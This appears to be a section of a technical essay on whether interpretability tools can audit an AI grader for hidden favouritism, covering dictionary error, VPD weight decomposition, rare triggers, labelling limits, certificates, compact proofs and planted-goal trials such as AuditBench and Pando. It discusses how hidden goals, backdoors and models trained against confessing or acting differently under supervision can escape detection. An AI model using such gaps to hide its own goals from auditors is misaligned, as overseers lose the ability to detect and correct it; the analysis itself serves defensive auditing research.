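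Direct measurements suggest that these errors matter a lot in some places. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) studied how Pythia-70M matches verbs to their subjects. Removing the errors of the residual-stream dictionaries severely disrupted performance, while removing those of the MLP and attention dictionaries did less damage. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything earlier layers have passed on, whereas an MLP or attention output is a single addition to it. Although Pythia-70M is very small, auditors can't assume the errors are harmless in the residual stream, where they usually place dictionaries.

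Some of the error comes from directions that a better dictionary could include. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text only. On that text they left a smaller error than Google's general dictionaries, and less of it was linearly predictable from the activation. Training on gradings might help an auditor in the same way. The rest of the error is harder to recover. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* trained new dictionaries on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately, and the dictionary for the nonlinear part had a less accurate reconstruction and less interpretable latents. A commenter on the post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* suggests that dictionaries may also leave out small features that span several dimensions, because each would take up several latents and barely improve the reconstruction. If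 so, a feature like direction B would be especially likely to end up in the error.

Weight decomposition can also leave a mechanism in its remainder. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the delta-components have a mean squared entry of only 0.0000024, but a 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, so their squares would add up to about 1.4. A sum that large is enough for a rank-one mechanism that reads one direction and writes it out at 1.19 times its original length.

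Training strongly discourages leaving such a mechanism there. At the published coefficient of 10 million, it would add about 0.5 to the loss, and moving it into an unused subcomponent would avoid that penalty. The penalty depends only on the weights, so it applies even if no training text activates the mechanism. Dictionaries of activations have no equivalent. The mechanism is therefore more likely to be among the subcomponents, though it may be in pieces, and may be among those that VPD marks as unimportant. An adversary can still do great damage by removing those, so the second premise remains unproven for weight decomposition as well.

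### One token in ten million

Suppose the grader's favouritism affects one token in ten million, and a decomposition that misses it has a KL divergence of 10 nats on each of those tokens. This adds 0.000001 nats to the average. VPD's average under random masks is about 0.24 nats, or 240,000 times as much, so nobody could detect the omission from the average. Yet a grader that reads a billion tokens a day would show favouritism 100 times a day.

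The table shows how often various training runs would meet such a behaviour if it occurred at this rate, independently, in their texts.

| Training run | Tokens | Expected occurrences | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weight decomposition of a GPT-2 matrix | 16,384 | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| Low-rank adaptation of the model to a dictionary | 15 million | 1.5 | 22% |
| Karvonen's output-based finetune | 25 million | 2.5 | 8% |
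| End-to-end dictionaries of Braun and colleagues | 410 million | 41 | Almost zero |
| Transcoders compared with VPD | 500 million | 50 | Almost zero |
| VPD | 13.1 billion | 1,311 | Almost zero |

VPD's total comes from 400,000 training steps, each with 64 sequences of 512 tokens. The behaviour would appear about once every 305 steps. On that step, complete failure on the token would raise the batch's average by only 0.0003 nats. The training code also clips the subcomponents' gradients to a norm of 0.01, which limits how far any single batch can correct them.

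However, the sparsity penalty does not itself favour dropping the behaviour. The penalty for using a subcomponent and the error from omitting it both arise only on tokens where the behaviour occurs. At the published weights, marking one subcomponent as fully important on a single token in a batch adds 0.0003 to the loss, counting both the importance and the frequency terms. If the adversarial masks removed it completely, the error of 10 nats would add 5, because that term has a weight of 0.5. That is more than 16,000 times the penalty for keeping the subcomponent, however rare the behaviour is. The difficulty is that training has to form the subcomponent and teach the importance network to recognise when the model needs it, all within about 1,300 scattered examples.

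Dictionaries have an additional problem because a latent used for a rare feature is not available to reduce the error on common text. On artificial data whose features varied widely in frequency, Korznikov and colleagues found that the best of the four designs, TopK, recovered only 43% of the true directions. It had recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common. VPD has less of this problem, since roughly three quarters of its subcomponents go unused.

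Spare subcomponents create a different risk, which is that the auditor could mistake a rarely used subcomponent for a dead one. Even if training has learned a subcomponent perfectly, if it is fully important on only one token in ten million, its average importance is one in ten million, a tenth of VPD's cutoff for counting as live. The published analysis would then count it among the 28,940 subcomponents it treats as dead.

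The cutoff is sensible because the developers found that many subcomponents have tiny importances that mean nothing, so counting every nonzero value would be misleading. But an importance of 1 on one token in ten million gives the same average as an importance of 0.0001 on one token in a thousand. An auditor should sort the dead subcomponents by their highest importance on any token, then read the texts where those peaks occur.

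If the trigger never occurs in the training data, using 13 billion tokens of it is no better than using 16,384. Larger samples can only bound how often something happens in text of the same kind, which makes formal guarantees attractive. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) seeks such guarantees.

### Labels from thirty examples

Even if the decomposition contains the favouritism mechanism, the auditor still has to recognise it, usually from a label written by a language model.

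VPD's labels are based on at most 30 randomly sampled examples per subcomponent, each with 20 tokens of context on either side. If 2% of a subcomponent's uses involve the developer's own models and the rest involve clear prose, there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 examples shows the second role. It would take about 150 examples to have a 95% chance of including it even once, and one example out of 150 would probably not change such a short label. The context is also short, so if the author's name appears in the prompt 200 tokens before the subcomponent becomes important, the labelling model's input does not include it.

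*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found many latents with several meanings. It tested whether the latents of GPT-2 dictionaries distinguish different senses of the same word. Depending on the layer, 18 to 32% of active latents did not, and the figures were nearly the same for a dictionary four times as large. One latent was about equally active across the senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", so no short label for it would be much use to an auditor.

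A good score for the label doesn't rule this out. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a latent for the word "too" that combined two senses, as in "too hot" and "me too". Its automatic label mentioned only the first, yet scored 0.727 on a test of how well the label predicts where the latent is active. After a different kind of training separated the senses, the latent for "too hot" scored only 0.681, so an auditor who trusted the scores would have preferred the incomplete label.

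For latents that are rarely active, the score may not test the label at all. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. In such a sample, any label that predicts "inactive" for every token would be right.

Common latents can be harder to interpret than rarer ones. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of dictionaries and found that the latents with the largest average share of total activation were less interpretable than others and more often near-duplicates. The ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some dictionaries more than 30%. An average score that counts every latent equally gives these ten almost no weight, but a mistake about one of them distorts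 the account of many gradings.

The auditor also can't assume that an inactive latent means its feature is absent, because absorption or a small change in wording can keep the latent inactive when the feature is present. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off latents that were active on the noun alone. Many of the lost latents, though not all, were still detectable in earlier layers, usually on the noun itself, so in those cases the model had computed the information before it disappeared from the layer under study. If "essay" activates an authorship latent and "short essay" does not, the auditor can't conclude that the grader has lost the information about the author.

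Testing the parts directly for favouritism would be safer than relying on general labels. The auditor can present the same answers under different authors' names and record which parts change. This doesn't require a correct label, and it can expose a second role that makes up only 2% of a latent's ordinary use. Even if nothing in the grader depended on authorship, a test at the 5% level would flag about 500 of 10,000 parts by chance, so the auditor would need to repeat it on new answers and then ablate the parts that are flagged again. The test works for all families of methods, but it only finds the kinds of favouritism the auditor thought to test for.

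### Goals that are always active

Rare triggers may be the wrong thing to worry about. Critics of parameter decomposition have objected that the circuits most worth finding, such as those for reasoning about consequences or sustaining a deception, may be useful on a large share of tokens. In ordinary text they might be active on perhaps one token in 10,000, then become much more active after later training if the model relies on them for deception. VPD looks for parts that the model needs only some of the time, so it could have trouble finding a goal that is always active.

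VPD's developers reply that it can find parts in constant use, such as the query and key subcomponents for attending to the previous token. They concede that many circuits in the same layer, all used on every token, would be hard to separate. They don't know whether VPD can currently separate two circuits that are both active on almost all tokens, but argue that it should be possible in theory because separating them would lower the training loss.

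The algebra supports them, except in the limiting case. Suppose a matrix is the sum of two rank-one circuits, one for judging quality and one for favouring the grader's own family. The matrix has rank two, and it can be split into two rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. Most of these splits mix the circuits, so the model needs both pieces whenever either circuit is active. If each circuit is independently active on a fraction f of tokens, the correct split has 2f important pieces per token on average, and a mixed split has 2(2f − f²).

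| Each circuit active on | Correct split | Mixed split | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.500 | 0.500 |
| 99% | 1.980 | 2.000 | 0.020 |
| 100% | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |

The correct split has a lower importance penalty whenever the circuits are sometimes inactive, and the reduction is as large when they are active 99% of the time as when they are active 1% of the time. If they are always active, the penalty doesn't favour the correct split. The previous-token example doesn't test this difficulty, because its two subcomponents are in different matrices and training never had to separate them.

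An auditor should therefore include other kinds of text besides gradings, so that the circuits for quality and favouritism are each idle on some of the texts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests decomposing a model on a subset of the data to save compute. But on gradings alone, both circuits could be active nearly all the time, and VPD might mix them into two parts that both look like "grading".

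Dictionaries face the same problem, since a sparsity penalty increases with every token on which a latent is active, but they still learn some frequently active latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied latents in Gemma 2 2B dictionaries that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and argues that they represent real features rather than training faults. An auditor who filtered them out as noise might discard a goal that is always active.

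How sparsely models work in general is still uncertain. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the small part of a model's computation graph that best approximates its full output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the most likely next tokens, which would normally include a verdict of "pass" or "fail". This is encouraging for methods that assume sparse use. But a part of the graph can be enough to produce the usual verdict and still leave out other parts that might change it, as the six-subcomponent explanation of "her" showed.

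### Whether a goal has to be a part

All of these methods assume that the model has separable parts. The VPD researchers explicitly assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise nobody could decompose it into functional units. They add in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

How separable tasks appear depends on the size of the units. When Li and Subramani treated whole attention heads and MLPs as units, removing one task's circuit damaged another task about as much as its own. With one of their two ways of choosing circuits, the difference averaged 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. With individual neurons it averaged 29 points, so those circuits were specific to their tasks. But typically only 4% of the neurons that mattered on a given prompt belonged to the task's shared circuit.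 In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of dictionary latents were about as specific as those made of neurons, and somewhat more consistent. None of these types of unit gave a part that was both specific to a task and present in most examples of it.

A preference could also be spread over many parts that each mainly do something else. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents for style, vocabulary and formatting each raise the log-odds of "pass" by 0.0005 when the answer comes from the developer's own models. Together they add 0.5, five times the limit proposed earlier for the search over masks, but removing any one changes the log-odds by only 1/200 of that limit. The auditor could identify every subcomponent, label each correctly by its main role, and truthfully report that none is a mechanism for favouritism, even though the grader still favours the developer's models.

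Such a grader arguably has a bias rather than a goal, because nothing in it represents favouring the family as an aim. The distinction makes no difference to a rival developer whose answer failed, but it matters for predicting what the grader would do in new situations. A bias made of style preferences would probably disappear if someone rewrote the answers in a different style, while a mechanism that pursued the aim might find another way to identify the author.

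The auditor can avoid the difficulty by claiming instead that, among answers of equal quality, information about who wrote an answer does not change the grade through any combination of parts. To test this, the auditor would have to change all the parts that respond to authorship together, along with the remainder, and measure the total effect. In the example, replacing the activity of all 1,000 subcomponents with their activity on an equally good answer by a rival would reveal the full shift of 0.5. This works even if no single part could be called a goal, but the auditor still needs a set of parts that includes nearly all of the 1,000. An auditor who kept only the 100 strongest would measure a shift of 0.05 and pass the grader.

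## Bounds, proofs and trials with planted goals

An auditor who finds no favouritism in the grader still has to say how likely it is that the audit missed some. A random sample can put an upper bound on how often the grader misbehaves on text like the sample. A formal proof can cover every input, though the networks in the proofs below are tiny. Trials with planted goals measure how often an audit finds a goal that someone put in the model.

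### What a clean sample rules out

The simplest bound needs no decomposition. If the grader fails in a fraction p of gradings, the chance that n independent gradings contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. After 10,000 clean gradings, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. A single failure would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

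The auditor would need about 30 million clean tokens to lower the limit to one token in ten million, and three billion to lower it to one failure a day for a grader that reads a billion tokens a day.

The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the test catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Favouritism is hard to see in a single grade, so the auditor would do better to have the model grade each answer twice, under different authors' names, and count a failure whenever the grade changes.

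The rule also assumes independent samples. If the auditor makes 10,000 gradings by rewording the prompts for 100 essays, the sample may be little more informative than 100 independent gradings, for which the limit is 3%. The limit applies only to the kind of text in the sample.

### A certificate for dictionaries

In June 2026, *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* applied similar statistics to sparse autoencoders. It uses the model's loss with a dictionary inserted to calculate a certificate, which is an upper bound on the original model's average loss on new text. A low enough bound is meant to show that the dictionary preserves much of what the model uses to make predictions.

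The researchers first run a calibration text through the model and collect every latent that is ever among the 64 strongest on a token. They then take separate test samples of 32 tokens each and measure the loss with the dictionary inserted and restricted to this collection, the change in loss that the unrestricted dictionary causes, and the share η of samples that need a latent outside the collection. The bound is

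loss with dictionary + change in loss + Δ·η + sampling margin

Here Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. Mixing the model's probabilities half and half with a uniform guess keeps Δ finite. The sampling margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 samples, the four terms are 6.2, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.75 bits, which add up to a bound of 7.9 bits that holds with 95% confidence.

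The researchers count a bound as informative if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens in the vocabulary. They got informative bounds for all three models they tested, with dictionaries at one layer each. The losses are in bits.

| Model | Samples | Model's own loss | Loss with dictionary | Certified bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2,000 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
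| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 17.0 |

A bound counts as informative if it is better than uniform guessing, which is a very weak standard. At layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, inserting the dictionary changes the most likely next token 64% of the time, but the bound is still informative, at 12.6 bits, with enough samples. At layers 4 to 16, the dictionaries damage the model so much that no number of samples would make the bound informative.

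The certificate bounds the model's loss at 7.9 bits, but measuring the original model directly on 10,000 samples gives a tighter bound of 5.5 bits, according to the paper. The certificate is therefore useful only as evidence about the dictionary. Its bound is also 2.6 bits above the model's measured loss. For the average loss to reach 7.9 bits, the model would have to reach the maximum possible loss on about a fifth of the samples, so the certificate is compatible with a great deal of undetected misbehaviour.

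One of the paper's additional experiments shows how little average loss depends on rare latents. The experiment removed every latent that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text, which left 86% of the dictionary. Although 89% of the test samples needed at least one missing latent, the average loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. The certified bound rose from 7.9 to 22.9 bits because its formula assigns the worst possible loss to every such sample. For an auditor looking for a rare goal, η is therefore more useful than the loss.

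The guarantee covers only text from the distribution that the researchers sampled. When they corrupted the text but kept the original collection of latents, the bounds stayed informative with 15% of the tokens replaced at random, but not with every token replaced. Both tests required new measurements on the corrupted text. A certificate for ordinary web pages therefore doesn't extend to prompts with a trigger phrase that those pages lack.

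An auditor could apply the same statistics to favouritism by measuring how much the grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when only the author's name changes. With 10,000 samples, the margin would be 1.2 percentage points. If no grades change, the rule of three gives a much tighter limit of 0.03%, but this applies to how often grades change, not by how much.

### Limiting false alarms

Testing thousands of latents for a connection to authorship will produce many false alarms. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) adapts a statistical method called knockoffs to limit them. Enkhbayar used it to look for latents in Pythia-70M that carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative.

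For each latent, the method generates an artificial twin that correlates with the other latents in the same way but was produced without using the reviews' labels. A simple classifier then learns to predict the labels from the latents and their twins together. Each latent's score is

W = |classifier's weight on the latent| − |classifier's weight on its twin|

A latent with no useful information is as likely to lose to its twin as to beat it. The number of latents that score below −t is therefore an estimate of how many scored above t by luck. The method chooses the smallest t for which

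(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar tested 512 latents on 4,096 sentences, and 129 passed. With that many passing, at most 11 latents can have scored as far below zero as the passing threshold is above it. If the method's assumptions hold, on average no more than 10% of the latents that pass should be false discoveries.

The guarantee doesn't limit how many relevant latents the method misses. A procedure that selected nothing would make no false discoveries but miss every relevant latent. A latent that carries relevant information can fail the test if its signal is weak or if another latent carries the same information. Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the tested latents carry no relevant information therefore doesn't follow.

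The experiment also covered only the 512 most active of the dictionary's 32,768 latents, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that this choice may miss rare but important ones. The assumptions are doubtful too, since the twins come from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas latents are never negative and usually zero. Knockoffs could help an auditor decide which of several hundred suspicious latents to investigate first, but they would not justify declaring the others harmless.

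### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof about a network can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Running a network on every possible input can prove that it always behaves well, but this is impossible for a language model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed that understanding a network's mechanism can make such a proof much shorter.

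They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. For example, the right answer for 12, 50, 7, 31 is 50. Each model has a single attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the number one below, so the largest number normally gets most of the attention, and the head copies it to the output.

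Each proof consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that the model's true accuracy is never below that minimum. A record of the program's run is part of the proof, so a faster program gives a shorter proof. The simplest program tries all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

A better program uses the model's structure. If a model with one attention layer is right on all the relevant simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the mixed input. This reduces the work to about 64³ cases. The fastest programs also use the model's mechanism. Numbers far below the largest get little attention, so these programs can treat them as a group and assume the worst about which of them is present.

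| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Model's structure | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Structure and mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Structure and mechanism, with cruder estimates of the worst case | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The models' true accuracy is 99.9% in every row. A proof that uses the mechanism is about 67 million times shorter than one that tries every input, but the accuracy it guarantees is 30 percentage points lower because the explanation only approximates what the model does.

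### What an unexplained remainder does to the bound

Gross and colleagues assume that whatever the explanation leaves out always takes the most harmful value possible, so a small remainder can ruin the guarantee. In these models, a single matrix describes the attention from each number to each other number. Its strongest direction is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a rank-one approximation is very accurate. But that matrix is a product of several others. When they approximated each of those separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. Another version, which approximated a different part of the model and used a crude error bound, guaranteed an accuracy of 0.0003%.

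The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose a remainder changes an activation by 0.001, and each of the next 12 layers could at most double the change. A proof based only on these limits would have to allow for a change of about 4, even if in practice the layers shrink it. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, but an auditor worried about a hidden trigger needs a worst-case guarantee.

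In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 100 networks with one hidden layer, each of which had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to try every input. They guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. For roughly half of the 100, the guaranteed accuracy was zero, although every network was almost always right. Inspection showed that many of the networks with poor guarantees departed from the proposed mechanism, for instance by lacking some of its parts.

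The proofs therefore exposed gaps in the explanation that other tests had missed. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network had passed a series of interventions on the model, but Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated these interventions on a network they knew the explanation did not fit. The earlier explanation also gave a guarantee of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the explanation may be partly right or the proof unnecessarily pessimistic.

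*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess any explanation of a network's mechanism. In principle, that includes weight decompositions. The limit is network size. The language model decomposed with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) has about 8,000 times as many weights as the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, which have about 8,300.

VPD's results also suggest that the remainder would be a serious obstacle. An adversary that varied only the parts marked unimportant changed the outputs by 40 nats. A proof that let those parts take any value between absent and intact would have to allow for at least that much damage, and possibly more, because it must cover the worst case, which the adversary may not have found.

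Even a successful proof would have to establish the right property. A guarantee of 99.9% accuracy over 16.8 million inputs allows failures on almost 17,000 of them, and a trigger could be among these. To rule out favouritism, the auditor would have to prove that changing the author's name never changes the grade. Inspection also has theoretical limits. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of network a malicious trainer can insert behaviour that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights.

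### Audits of models with planted goals

Researchers can also plant a goal in a model and measure how often auditors who don't know the goal find it. In a March 2025 trial by Marks and colleagues, the planted goal was to exploit flaws in how training scored the model's answers. Three of the four human teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Trials like this are hard to repeat because a team that knows the goal can't take part again.

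For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 behaviours. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, the versions then received different types of training against confessing. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

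With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding a tool that generated many varied text fragments for the model to continue helped most, raising the rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped in individual cases, such as the planted scepticism about AI regulation, but gave little benefit overall on any type of model. This may be partly because the autoencoder tool read activations from only 50 generic prompts, where a behaviour that depends on a particular context would rarely be active.

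The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

We can use these rates to judge a clean audit. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the grader has a hidden goal. If the audit would find such a goal 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. With a success rate of 22%, it lowers the chance only to 8%. The assumption about false alarms is generous, because the agent in AuditBench had to make ten guesses about every model. Its success rate doesn't measure how often it would correctly clear a model without a planted goal.

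The rule of three applies to the trials as well. Even if a method found all 14 behaviours, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that the method misses fewer than about one in five behaviours of this kind. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 different planted goals with no misses.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial with simpler targets. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each using one to four of ten listed facts. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy based on how closely it was supervised. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI agent then had to predict a model's further decisions from ten it had seen and the output of one interpretability tool.

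When the models gave true explanations, asking them worked at least as well as any tool for analysing their internals. The table shows the agent's accuracy on models that had not been trained to explain themselves.

| Information besides the ten decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3% |
| Effect of small input changes (gradients) | 77.9% |
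| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% |

The latents mostly failed because they did not distinguish facts that the model used from facts that merely appeared in the prompt. Scores based on them were no better than chance at identifying which facts were in the rule. Similarly, a grader's latents could show that the model had registered the author's name but not whether the name affected the grade.

These poor results may understate what dictionaries can do, because AuditBench and Pando both used public dictionaries made for the models before anyone planted the behaviours. Such a dictionary may have no latent for something a model learned later. Neither trial reports results for a dictionary trained on the model's outputs or for a weight decomposition. Testing weight decomposition this way would take a lot of compute, since each altered model would need its own decomposition.

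### Goals that arise in training

A detection rate for planted goals is only partly informative about goals that a model picks up by itself. Planting a goal usually involves short, narrow extra training, which tends to leave unusual traces in the activations. In AuditBench, this training made only low-rank changes to each weight matrix. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be spread much more widely. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit for this reason.

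In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected surprising responses from ordinary models and changed the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30. An AI agent then had to predict from the original conversation whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour.

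Sparse autoencoders and two tools that describe activations in words gave the agent no advantage, although all three kinds of tool had helped in earlier trials with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that a planted secret often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so the auditor only needs to look for something out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour, they say, is usually in the prompt itself. The tools typically showed both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one led to the other.

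The grader could be a case of this kind. If it came to favour its own family during training, the author's name would be in the prompt and nothing in the activations would look out of place. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding causes may require access to the weights or circuits, which is a reason to try weight decomposition. But their test didn't allow the agent to intervene on the model, which an auditor of the grader could do.

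Planted goals can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained to conceal their behaviour, while a model that acquired a goal by accident might not have had such training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in medical models. The audits found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. For audits that did not look inside the models, success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. Before applying a detection rate to the grader, an auditor should therefore check whether the grader discloses its reasons as readily as the models in the trial did.

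### How developers word their findings

Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Karvonen and colleagues discuss Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). Three of the team's four lead and supporting researchers work at Anthropic. In both cards, Anthropic used interpretability tools on questions whose answers are not independently known, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues say most of these examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

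The caution is appropriate, because nobody knows the tools' error rates on such questions. A common defence is that researchers need the tools only to suggest hypotheses, which they can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases of tools being used this way, and in each one a language model could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Even where the defence works, it supports only positive findings. If a tool suggests no hypothesis of favouritism, the auditor has nothing to test and can report in the card only that the tool found none.
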